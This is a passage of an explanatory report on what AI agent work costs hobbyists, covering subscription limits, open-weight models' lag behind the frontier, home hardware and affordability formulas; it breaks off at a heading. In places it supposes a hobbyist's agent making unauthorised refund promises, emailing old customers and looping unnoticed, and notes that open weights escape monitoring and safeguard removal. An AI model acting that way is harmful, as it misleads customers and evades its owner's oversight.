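The companies mostly don't say how many hours of agent work a plan includes. OpenAI counts messages, but one message can involve anything from correcting a comma to a job of a hundred turns, which is probably why its limit for Astra ranges from 5 to 45 messages every five hours. Weekly limits may also apply, so subscribers can't calculate a monthly total from the five-hour figure.

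The available figures in hours come from old complaints. pforret's *Timeline of Claude Session Limits* collects reports from the autumn of 2025, when people on the $20 Claude plan said they were getting 6 to 8 hours a week instead of the 40 to 80 they had expected. Some on the $200 plan used up a week's allowance in three days. Satisfied users rarely file bug reports, so the typical subscriber probably did better. Seven hours a week is about 30 hours a month, compared with the 54 inferred from the June test. By either figure, a $20 plan buys an hour or two of agent work a day.

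A more expensive plan doesn't necessarily give more usage per dollar. Anthropic's next plan, Max, costs $100 a month and gives five times the usage of the $20 plan, both every five hours and every week, according to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*. The price per unit of work is therefore the same, and the main gain is access to a better model. Anthropic also says it may limit use in other ways "at our discretion" and doesn't guarantee uninterrupted service.

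### A year of changing rules

Anthropic's best-known restriction came in April 2026, when its plans stopped covering OpenClaw and similar outside harnesses. People could still log in with their Claude accounts, but they had to buy extra usage or pay by the token, which typically cost OpenClaw users $25 to $60 a day. Boris Cherny of Anthropic said that "our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" (The Decoder, *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers*, 2026). Anthropic offered each affected subscriber a one-time credit worth a month's fee.

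Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator and by then an OpenAI employee, accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's popular features into its own product and then shutting OpenClaw out. But Anthropic was short of computing capacity, and it relaxed its limits when it got more. In May it doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits after SpaceX agreed to supply all the computing power of a 300-megawatt data centre, 9to5Google reported. From 13 May it also temporarily raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%, and it later extended the increase to the end of August (*Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026).

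Also on 13 May, Anthropic announced a much harsher rule for everyone else's software. From 15 June, work through outside apps or the Agent SDK (Anthropic's kit for building agents on Claude) would no longer count against the plan. Subscribers would instead get a separate monthly credit of $20, $100 or $200, matching their fee. But The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use* points out that Anthropic would deduct this work from the credit at full list prices.

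For an outside agent on the $200 plan, the credit would have cut the monthly allowance from up to $8,000 of tokens to $200. By the June table, that is a drop from 1,070 hours a month to 27. Zed (2026), which makes a code editor that works with several companies' agents, estimated that the plans had subsidised such use by a factor of 15 to 30. It gave no method, but the estimate is close to what SemiAnalysis measured a month later. Zed also told its customers that they could avoid the change by running Anthropic's own command-line program in a window inside the editor. The same job on the same model would then still count against the plan.

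The change never took effect. Anthropic paused it just before the deadline, saying it wanted to fit the plan better to how people use Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* (2026) connects the retreat to competition. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) confirms that the Agent SDK and third-party apps still draw on the subscription. OpenClaw had started to work through the SDK, so an owner who sets it up that way can apparently use his plan again, and the April exclusion now seems much weaker. On 7 October, Anthropic introduced monthly credits for metered use, but as an addition to its more expensive plans.

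OpenAI also changed its limits back and forth. In August 2026 it brought back the five-hour limit for its $20 subscribers, which Android Authority's *Bad news* (2026) attributes to the need to manage computing power. The $100 and $200 plans stayed exempt. In the autumn OpenAI halved the $200 plan's usage, then reversed the cut after subscribers complained and raised the allowances of other plans too, according to TechRadar's *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'*. New $200 subscribers may not benefit, because OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists a lower allowance for those who don't qualify for the old terms.

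Anthropic meanwhile removed the five-hour limit for verified accounts on Ultra, its most expensive personal plan, but kept the weekly limit. Ultra seems to have replaced the $200 version of Max, which Anthropic now sells only at $100. The change matters more for agents than for people, because a long job can now run overnight without a pause. A mistake can also continue for longer before the account reaches its limit.

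OpenAI's next change, due in December 2026, was to merge the allowances for ChatGPT and Codex. Mynavi News' *ChatGPTの利用制限、12月から変更へ* (2026) explains that OpenAI is building agent functions into the main ChatGPT service. Quick "Instant" chats won't count toward the shared allowance, but harder questions will. If the lens seller's agent spends the night rewriting his listings, he may have little left the next day for researching a rare lens. Business Today's *ChatGPT paid plans get combined Codex usage limit from December* reports that a small group would get the new system early, and that OpenAI doesn't expect most users to wait for resets more often than before. OpenAI hasn't published the allowances needed to check this.

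### What the fee doesn't include

The $20 Claude plan doesn't include Anthropic's strongest generally available models. Subscribers could use Fable 5 within their allowance until July 2026, when Anthropic began charging them list prices and gave them a one-time $100 credit. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* sets the same terms for Fable 5.1. A hundred-turn run on the newer Fable 5.2 costs $5.98, so an extra $20 buys three runs. People on the $100 plan can use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable, which uses it up faster than other models.

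Anthropic originally planned to remove Fable from subscriptions altogether. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* suggests it relented because OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, which performed about as well for a third of the cost. SemiAnalysis had predicted in June that companies might sell their newest models only by the token, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (2026). That more or less came true within weeks for people spending $20 a month, but so far it hasn't for those spending $100 or more.

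OpenAI also limits speed by plan. Only its $500 plan includes the "Ultrafast" versions of Astra and Sol, so hobbyists still get slower agents than richer customers can buy. A faster agent gets more done before anyone notices a mistake.

Some capabilities aren't for sale to ordinary subscribers at any price. OpenAI has reserved the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra for selected customers, so a hobbyist paying $200 or even $500 a month can't get an agent with all of Astra's skill at breaking into computers. Cheaper tokens won't change that unless OpenAI lifts the restriction or someone else offers the same ability, perhaps in a model that anyone can download.

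Checks on customers could work in the same way, but they are better suited to stopping criminals than careless people. A criminal may avoid a service that checks identities, but the lens seller has nothing to hide and would pass. His agent also doesn't need any restricted function, because promising refunds and emailing old customers takes only ordinary ability and the passwords he gave it.

### Technology or company policy?

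A subscriber's real price is the list price divided by the discount, s. Technology lowers the list price of a given ability fairly steadily, by a factor of about 2.2 in six months if the rate is fivefold a year. Company policy sets s, and for outside agents on a $200 Claude plan, s would have dropped from about 40 down to 1 in one day in June if Anthropic hadn't reversed its decision. Over a few months, then, policy affects what a subscriber can run far more than technology does.

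Over several years, falling costs should come to matter more than larger discounts. A company can raise the discount from a factor of 1 to 40 once, but it can hardly go on to 1,600, whereas better algorithms and chips can keep cutting the cost of the same work. Falling costs also make an existing allowance cheaper to provide. SemiAnalysis expected in June that serving models as good as Opus 4.8 on a $20 plan could soon become profitable. The newest models would still be expensive to serve, so their discount is the most likely to disappear.

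But the companies can't set s however they like. They have raised limits when they got more computing power and tightened them when it ran short. Competition discourages them from tightening limits. Megalaa and colleagues say that the goodwill OpenAI earned by resetting its customers' meters early forced Anthropic to withdraw planned cuts several times. A chip shortage that hit both companies at once would remove that pressure, and a hobbyist's full-time agent could become a part-time one within a billing cycle.

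## How far behind the frontier are models that anyone can download?

The lens seller can get around these rules with an open-weight model, because nobody can take back parameters he has downloaded. He can pay a hosting company by the token to run the model, as some OpenClaw users did after Anthropic's April 2026 exclusion, or he can run a smaller one on his own computer. The hosted models are far more capable, but he avoids every company's usage limits only by running a model on his own machine.

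### How many months behind?

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models, whose parameters aren't released, by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the highest-scoring open model so far and found the last date on which the best model overall wasn't significantly better. The time since that date is the day's lag, and four months is the average of these daily lags.

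The result depends on what counts as significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. It uses a generous rule: an open model has caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of the resamples. If the open model must also have the higher score in the original data, the average lag grows to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. That was higher than GPT-5 (150.0) but lower than Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which Google had released five months earlier.

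Other trackers report shorter lags because they measure on the day a model comes out. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* describes one by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, who found that open models were mostly two to six months behind at release. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 when Fable was 64 days old. On 3 December, Kimi was still the best open model, but Fable was 93 days old. The lag grows every day until a better open model comes out, and Epoch AI's daily average includes that growth.

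A lag in months also doesn't show how much better the newest closed model is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but the closed model Claude Fable 5 already had 60.

All these estimates rely heavily on public benchmarks, which probably make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't see, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open models tune them more heavily for public tests. But some hosts run open models badly, which could lower their scores on private tests. If the factor of two is right, Epoch AI's estimate of four months would become nearly eight.

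### Longer tasks, longer lags

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models hack into computers, which takes a lot of agent work. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two open models from 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind closed models of similar ability. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also had the models attempt a simulated attack on a company network, whose 32 steps would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new.

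Both open models did relatively worse on the long task, although AISI calls this weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The second problem would matter much more to someone using an agent to run a shop.

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results, but its figures agree with other work on cyber tasks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model at hacking when it came out, but well below the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Epoch AI also found a gap of about seven months on a very different test that asks models to reason about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

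The evidence on ordinary office and coding work is mostly opinion. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. It seems a fair guess that a hosted open agent is about six months behind the frontier, and perhaps eight on long jobs.

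### What a hosted open model costs

AISI also estimated the cost of a 100-million-token run on the simulated network, at the prices the models' developers advertised in mid-2026. The table applies the resulting average price per token to the earlier hundred-turn run, which uses 10.15 million tokens, and to repeating that run every hour for a month.

| Model | 100 million tokens | Hundred-turn run | Nonstop 30-day month |
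|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 | $8.63 | $6,212 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $4.67 | $3,362 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.12 | $87 |

A hobbyist with $200 a month could keep two V4-Pro agents running nonstop, but could run GLM-5.2 for only 43 hours. V4-Pro, the cheaper of the two, did badly on the long attack. On short tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. GLM-5.2 saved much less, costing $6.12 compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6.

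Open models aren't always cheaper. By November, the hundred-turn run cost $3.98 on Opus 5.5, less than on GLM-5.2 at its mid-2026 price, because Anthropic charged so little for cached text. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of OpenRouter's catalogue, finds that closed models list at a median of 5.6 times the price of open ones, with no clear change since 2023. But it doesn't compare models of equal ability, so it can't show what a buyer would save on the same work.

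A hobbyist can sometimes afford an expensive hosted open agent by saving for several months. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could create working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It did so for six releases, and each cost roughly $1,000, or five months of a $200 monthly budget.

### What fits on one graphics card

The main study of home use is Epoch AI's from August 2025. Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on one gaming graphics card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. It first worked out how large a model each card could hold:

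memory = parameters × 0.54 bytes + history + overhead

The figure of 0.54 bytes applies to a model compressed to about four bits per parameter. A history of 8,000 tokens takes about 6.6 gigabytes of memory, and other software takes two more. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes and can hold a model of about 27 billion parameters. The newer RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes and can hold about 40 billion.

Epoch AI then took the best small open models on four measures, fitted a straight line through their scores over time, and did the same for frontier models. The average distance between the two lines is the lag:

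| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (a broad exam) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (ratings from users' preferences) | 12.4 months |

The lag is longest in evaluations where people judge the answers. One would expect this if developers tune small models for particular tests. Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer than the lag it measures on benchmarks.

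Epoch AI had published no newer estimate for home hardware by the end of October 2026, but its index allows a rough update. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash is the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model that is small enough for an RTX 5090. It came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9, between OpenAI's o1 from December 2024 and o3 from April 2025, so it was 10 to 14 months behind. The uncertainty is large because the score's interval runs from 141 to 151, and the compression needed to fit the model on the card would reduce its quality somewhat. Still, a lag of about a year looks more realistic than six months.

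A forecast in Ahmad Osman's *The Desktop Frontier* (2026) implies a longer wait. Osman expects one RTX 5090 to run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. That would be around the start of 2028, about two years after Anthropic released closed models with similar hacking ability. Osman has a business interest in home AI, so he has little reason to be pessimistic.

### Memory, speed and long jobs

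The best open models need more memory than home machines have. Many of them use a design called mixture of experts, which activates only a small part of the model for each token. But the whole model still has to fit in graphics memory, as the blog Intelligibberish (2026) explains. A model might use only 32 billion of its trillion parameters at a time, but at 0.54 bytes each, the full trillion take up 540 gigabytes. Holding them would take 17 RTX 5090s, which would cost $34,000 at $2,000 a card.

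Stronger compression helps with mid-sized models. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* describes storing most of a model at about two bits per parameter and its most sensitive parts at higher precision. It credits mixture of experts with making models such as DeepSeek V4 Flash possible on consumer hardware. But even at two bits each, that model's 284 billion parameters take up 71 gigabytes, more than twice the memory of an RTX 5090.

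An agent's history also takes up memory on the graphics card. Epoch AI calculates that 20,000 tokens would take 15 gigabytes, which on an RTX 5090 leaves space for a model of only about 25 billion parameters. At that rate, the 200,000-token history of the seller's hundred-turn run would need about 150 gigabytes. Some newer designs store history more compactly, but a home agent will probably have to summarise its history often, losing details each time.

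Long prompts also slow the machine down. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) tested four open models on three of Nvidia's gaming cards. Doubling the length of the prompt roughly halved the output speed. Across all the requests it was handling at once, an RTX 5090 produced 411 tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts and 232 with 16,000-token prompts. A single agent that keeps its history in the card's memory should slow down less, because it doesn't have to process the whole prompt again on every turn.

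Compression seems to have little effect on single questions. Qwen3-8B got 87% of a set of school mathematics problems right when compressed to four bits, compared with 89% uncompressed. But small differences can add up over a long task. If any mistake ruins the job, a hypothetical model that gets 99% of its steps right would finish 37% of 100-step jobs, while one that gets 97% right would finish only 5%. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so the gap should be narrower in practice, but small models may also be worse at making those repairs. Denain's warning that heavily distilled models are brittle applies especially to models of this size.

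Models run at home can still score well on shorter agent tasks. Intelligibberish reports that Qwen 3.6 27B scores 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified and runs at 30 to 40 tokens a second on an RTX 4090. That is a respectable result for repairing software bugs, but it doesn't show how well the model would deal with angry customers over a month.

### The bill for a home agent

A home agent's value depends on how much it can write. At 35 tokens a second, it could write at most 91 million tokens in a 30-day month. Knoop and Holtmann consider OpenAI's GPT-5 mini roughly comparable to open models of this size. GPT-5 mini cost $2 per million output tokens in January 2026, so the same 91 million tokens would have cost $181.

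By comparison, a $2,000 card costs $56 a month over three years. It draws about 350 watts under load, which adds $30 of electricity a month at $0.12 per kilowatt-hour, for a monthly total of $86.

A graphics card is much better value when it runs several agents at once. In Knoop and Holtmann's tests, an RTX 5090 running Qwen3-8B served 16 simultaneous requests at a total of 889 tokens a second, or about 57 per request.

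| | One agent, 27 billion parameters | Sixteen agents, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written in a month | 91 million | 2.3 billion |
| Cost of similar hosted output | $181 (GPT-5 mini) | $922 (GPT-5 nano) |
| Card, spread over three years | $56 | $56 |
| Electricity | $30 | $23 |

The second column assumes short prompts of about 2,000 tokens and enough work to keep 16 agents busy, which few hobbyists have. Knoop and Holtmann calculate that an RTX 5090 pays for itself compared with GPT-5 nano in 292 days at 30 million tokens a day, but takes 24 years at one million.

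Hosted prices have also fallen since January. A month of nonstop hundred-turn runs on GPT-6 Luna costs $107, including everything the agent reads, and Luna is probably much stronger than any model that fits on the card. A home machine now saves someone running a single agent very little. It might save nothing in a country where electricity costs twice as much.

The price of the card is uncertain too. Knoop and Holtmann used $2,000 in January 2026, and Epoch AI put it at under $2,500 the previous August. Neither figure includes what the shortage of memory chips has since added to the upfront cost. If the card's price doubled to $4,000, the monthly cost would rise to $141 and a $2,000 budget would no longer cover the card. The buyer could instead choose a 16-gigabyte card, which cost $500 to $900 in January, but by Epoch AI's formula it can hold only about 12 billion parameters. With either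 card, the buyer also needs a computer to put it in.

### No account to close

For the budget argument, the small saving matters less than the fact that no provider controls the model. AISI lists this as one benefit of open weights, since a provider can't change or withdraw a model people are already using. It also worries AISI, because the developer can't monitor copies on private machines, ban their users or stop anyone from removing the safeguards.

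A careless owner also loses a safeguard, because the lens seller's agent has no allowance to run out and can keep going until he notices. If it gets stuck in a loop, it uses only about a dollar of electricity a day, so he is unlikely to notice from his bill. The main remaining limits are the speed of the card and the ability of a model that is a year or so out of date.

Most people who want a good open model still need a host, because the best ones are too large for home machines. A host can raise its prices or close an account, and a chip shortage would affect every host at once. But they are in a stronger position than people who use Claude or ChatGPT, because they can move to another company that runs the same model.

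The supply of new open models is less secure. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen4-Max as closed, although Alibaba had released the weights of smaller Qwen models. Other companies have filled such gaps so far. Franzen's *'Better than DeepSeek'* (2026) reports that the top open model on Artificial Analysis's index in September came from the phone and electric car maker Xiaomi. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led Raschka's ranking. If every developer stopped releasing weights, home agents would fall further behind the frontier, but people could keep using the models they had already downloaded.

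## How long after release can a hobbyist afford a frontier agent full time?

The lens seller can already rent a decent open-weight agent for less than $200 a month. The best agents cost many times more to keep running, so he has to wait until an equally good agent fits his budget.

That wait is the affordability lag. An agent that costs P dollars a month at release costs P/kᵗ after t years, where k is the yearly fall in price. The cost reaches his monthly budget, B, when t equals

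L = log(P/B) / log(k)

This is a rough calculation, not a published forecast. Companies rarely cut the original model's price enough for a hobbyist to run it full time, so he usually has to wait for a newer, cheaper model that can do the same work.

### The wait from $50 or $1,000 a day

In early 2026, an always-on OpenClaw assistant on a leading model cost its heavier users about $50 a day. That is $1,500 a month, or 7.5 times a hobbyist's budget of $200. The hobbyist would have to wait about 10 months to afford it if prices fall tenfold a year, 15 months if they fall fivefold and 22 months if they fall threefold.

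An assistant that costs one person $1,000 a day is hypothetical, though running three copies of GPT-6 Astra nonstop would have cost about that much in September 2026. The table gives the wait in years for both cases and for a single copy of Astra running nonstop.

| Cost at release | Monthly budget | Tenfold yearly fall | Fivefold | Threefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 a day | $200 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
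| $50 a day | $20 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| $358 a day (Astra) | $200 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| $358 a day (Astra) | $20 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| $1,000 a day | $200 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| $1,000 a day | $20 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 6.7 |

The wait depends more on how fast prices fall than on the starting cost. If prices fall fivefold a year, doubling the starting cost adds only about five months, and raising it twentyfold, from $50 to $1,000, adds less than two years. If they fall threefold a year instead, every wait is nearly 50% longer.

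### What the formula leaves out

The largest factor these estimates leave out is the subsidy in flat-rate plans. SemiAnalysis measured a 40-fold discount on Claude's $200 plan in June 2026. At that discount, the plan covers an agent that would otherwise cost $1,500 a month, so a hobbyist can afford it at release. For an agent that would otherwise cost $1,000 a day, the discount cuts the wait from 3.1 years to about 10 months if prices fall fivefold a year.

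If k comes from a token-price index such as Zhu's, an increase in tokens per task can lengthen the wait. If tokens become ten times cheaper in a year but the cheaper agent needs twice as many of them, the job becomes only five times cheaper. For an agent that starts at $50 a day, the wait then grows from 10 months to 15. Bai and colleagues found that token use varies widely even between repeated runs of one task, so two people with the same budget could become able to afford the agent months apart.

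A cheap agent could also match an expensive one's success rate but do more damage when it fails. A hobbyist would then be able to afford the cheap agent before it was a fair replacement for the expensive one. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) tests agents on 690 workplace tasks and counts harmful side effects, such as an email sent to the wrong person, separately from completed tasks.

The formula also assumes a constant rate. If the quarterly price decline instead slowed evenly from 66% to 32% over two years, in line with Emberson and Roodman's figures, prices would fall 7.5-fold in about six months and 150-fold in about a year and a half. The waits for agents are probably longer, because the rates come mostly from short questions.

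A shortage of computing power would have the opposite effect. Epoch AI thinks one is likely if current trends continue, particularly for the long-context work that agents depend on. It expects the price of frontier access to rise and everyday users to move to smaller models, but it also expects those models to match today's frontier quickly. Such a shortage would raise P more than it lowered k. A lasting doubling of prices would delay the seller by about five months at the fivefold rate.

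Running an agent full time is also a demanding standard. A small budget delays a single expensive job much less than it delays a full-time agent, because a hobbyist can save up for the job. Epoch AI gives the example of a job that costs $50,000 when an AI system can first do it, then $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years if prices fall tenfold a year. Someone with only $200 to spend would have to wait 2.4 years, but someone who saved $200 a month from the start could pay for it after 15 months, when the price would be about $2,800.

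### Checking the formula against past agents

The best agent on WorkBench in 2024 used GPT-4 and completed 43% of the tasks. *WorkBench Revisited* finds that Qwen3.5, a model family from Alibaba, now does better for about one-hundredth of the cost.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the Qwen3.5 family appeared 2.9 years later, in February 2026. By the formula, a hundredfold fall in price takes 2.0 years at tenfold a year, 2.9 at fivefold and 4.2 at threefold. The fivefold rate fits almost exactly, but partly by luck. Another cheap model may have reached 43% earlier, which would mean prices fell faster. Counting from 2024, when researchers first recorded the score, also gives a faster rate, about tenfold a year.

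The tasks have been public since 2024, so some of this apparent progress may come from models that saw them during training. GPT-4 also failed more than half the time on these tasks, and few people would have wanted to run it full time at any price. Claude Fable 5 now has the best score, 97.7%. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that the cost of reaching a fixed score on Aider, a coding benchmark, is falling, but cautions that this is the cost of running the benchmark, not of deploying and maintaining a product. The same caution applies to office work.

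A more recent case fits the formula badly. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, and running it nonstop cost about $6,200 a month at the prices AISI used, or 31 times a $200 budget. The formula gives a wait of 2.1 years at the fivefold rate. But within about five months, DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $87 a month, matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's short hacking tasks, though not in the long simulated attack. The hobbyist's wait was therefore over for short tasks but not for long ones, and an agent that runs a shop for a month has to handle long tasks.

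### If each new frontier agent costs more

So far, P has been the cost of one agent. If the cost at release rises by a factor of g each year, an agent that comes out r years from now has a lag of

L = (log(P/B) + r · log(g)) / log(k)

Each additional year before an agent's release therefore adds log(g)/log(k) years to the wait after it. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of testing the highest-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The next table starts from $50 a day and combines 3-fold growth with a fast fall in prices, then 18-fold growth with a slower fall.

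| Release | Cost rises 3-fold, prices fall 10-fold | Wait | Cost rises 18-fold, prices fall 5-fold | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $50 a day | 0.9 years | $50 a day | 1.3 years |
| In 1 year | $150 a day | 1.4 years | $900 a day | 3.0 years |
| In 2 years | $450 a day | 1.8 years | $16,200 a day | 4.8 years |
| In 3 years | $1,350 a day | 2.3 years | $291,600 a day | 6.6 years |

In the first case, the lag grows by almost half a year for each year of releases. In the second, it grows by 1.8 years. The hobbyist still gets better agents in both, because more and more past releases come within his budget. The newest agent he can afford advances through the sequence of releases at a speed of

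log(k) / (log(k) + log(g))

The hobbyist gains about eight months of frontier progress per calendar year in the first case and a little over four in the second, so the agent he can afford keeps improving but falls further behind the frontier.

The slow case can't last long, since hardly anyone would pay $291,600 a day for one agent. Even the threefold rise may be too high an estimate for an agent that runs all month. Redwood Research points out that costs have risen partly because models do larger tasks. A larger task takes up more of the month but doesn't necessarily raise the monthly bill, which depends on how fast the agent uses tokens and what each token costs. OpenAI's best model also became cheaper per task between September and November 2026. If starting costs stay flat, hobbyists will wait equally long to afford each new agent.

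### Does a small budget ever catch up?

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling costs, which together explain how a hobbyist can gain and fall behind at once. The lag measures the access effect, which is getting the same performance for less money. The performance effect, getting more performance for the same money, helps every spender. In their example of falling costs, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least 3.8-fold a year.

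They illustrate the two effects with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with constant spending. The large investor reaches some "Capability X" first. As efficiency improves, the company reaches it and later the individual does, but by then the other two can do much more. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes the same pattern among scientists. A given budget has so far bought better results every year, but at any time the researcher with the larger budget gets more.

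Pilz and colleagues allow that the gap can close when a task has what they call a performance ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra spending on that problem improves accuracy very little and smaller players can catch up. But where people compete directly, as in financial trading, someone with a tiny advantage can still take most of the reward.

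Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that small budgets will catch up much more generally. They compare a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a leading one who starts at $1,000 and increases spending 3.57-fold a year. Both benefit equally from better hardware (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold). Performance follows a scaling law for loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

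loss = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is effective computation, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. It grows 3.9-fold a year for the meek developer and 14-fold for the leader. The small exponent means that each further reduction in loss needs far more computation than the last. With A = 1070, α = 0.155 and C₀ as the computation both start with, the gap after t years is

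gap = A · (3.9ᵗ · C₀)^(−α) − A · (14ᵗ · C₀)^(−α)

Both terms shrink towards zero, but the leader's shrinks faster, so the gap first widens and then closes. Setting its rate of change to zero gives the time of the peak:

t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.9) / (α · ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years

The gap is then about 0.20. After ten years it falls to 0.09, even though the leader is spending about $336 million on training and the meek developer still spends $1,000. The timing of the peak depends heavily on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057, the peak comes after about ten years.

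A hobbyist usually rents a model instead of training one, so Gundlach and colleagues also model a user who can pay a fixed price per token. They assume that prices fall ninefold a year, the slowest rate in Epoch AI's first price study, and that the user can therefore run a model nine times larger each year for the same price. In their scaling law, a model ten times larger corresponds to a hundred times more training computation. The model the user can afford therefore improves fast enough to reach the frontier soon.

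That conclusion doesn't fit actual prices well. In these equations, the frontier model's effective size grows only about 2.2-fold a year, so its price per token should fall about fourfold a year. OpenAI's best model would then have become more than a hundred times cheaper between March 2023 and September 2026, but its price only roughly halved. Companies presumably used much of the efficiency gain to offer more expensive models, or kept some of it as profit. The equations also determine the price per token but don't limit how many tokens a task takes, so they are a poor guide to an agent's monthly bill.

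In their own data, models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had come much closer to the best scores on MMLU-Pro. But when they compared models by number of parameters, the gap seemed steady or even growing, and they call that evidence inconclusive.

They also raise objections to their own argument. It assumes that models learn to imitate a fixed body of human text, but they can learn new skills from reinforcement learning and artificial training data. A tiny difference in loss can also come with a large difference in ability, because a skill like arithmetic affects only a few of the words a model predicts. And a rich opponent can look for situations that a cheaper model handles badly.

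### The same gap on two scales

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) narrow the claim considerably in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up from the same group. They call a performance measure meek if the difference in performance between exponentially growing computing budgets eventually disappears, and mighty if it doesn't. Any measure with an upper limit is meek, since both budgets eventually bring performance close to that limit. A measure without one is generally meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is the computing budget. That function itself grows extremely slowly.

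The same ability can look weak or strong depending on how people measure it. Suppose an agent must get every step of a job right. If it makes a mistake on 1% of steps, it has an even chance of finishing a 69-step job. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises its accuracy per step by less than one percentage point, but gives it an even chance of finishing a 693-step job. The length of job it can finish has no upper limit, even though accuracy per step can't exceed 100%.

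Fogelson and colleagues apply this to METR's time horizons. They let the meek model follow the frontier's path at 55% of its speed, a figure that comes from the same kind of ratio as the hobbyist's progress through past releases. It falls between the two cases there (68% and 36%). Their published trend gives these results:

| | Frontier model | Meek model |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, early 2028 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours |
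| Time horizon, early 2033 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours |
| Success on four-hour tasks, early 2028 | 87% | 41% |
| Success on four-hour tasks, early 2033 | 99.9% | 92% |

These figures are stylised estimates, not forecasts. They are based on horizons doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year, but *The Customer Is the Builder* puts recent growth at about 7.1-fold a year, so the dates are probably too late.

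Coding tests show a similar contrast. In SWE-bench's own results, GPT-5-mini scored only about five points below GPT-5, and repeating the test with it costs $18 in total. By September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4%, so close to the maximum that the test could hardly show a gap. AISI's 32-step attack still showed a gap between an earlier version of V4 Pro and the closed models.

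Whether a hobbyist on a small budget catches up therefore depends on what they want an agent to do. The lens seller needs correct replies and sensible prices, and once an agent provides both almost perfectly, he gains little from a better one. The same applies to some harmful abilities. Fogelson and colleagues give the examples of automating a phishing campaign and reliably reproducing a software vulnerability, where much of the danger may arrive once a model passes a fixed threshold. A cheap model that has passed it is no safer because a frontier model is far better, unless defenders use the frontier model well.

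### The lag as time to prepare

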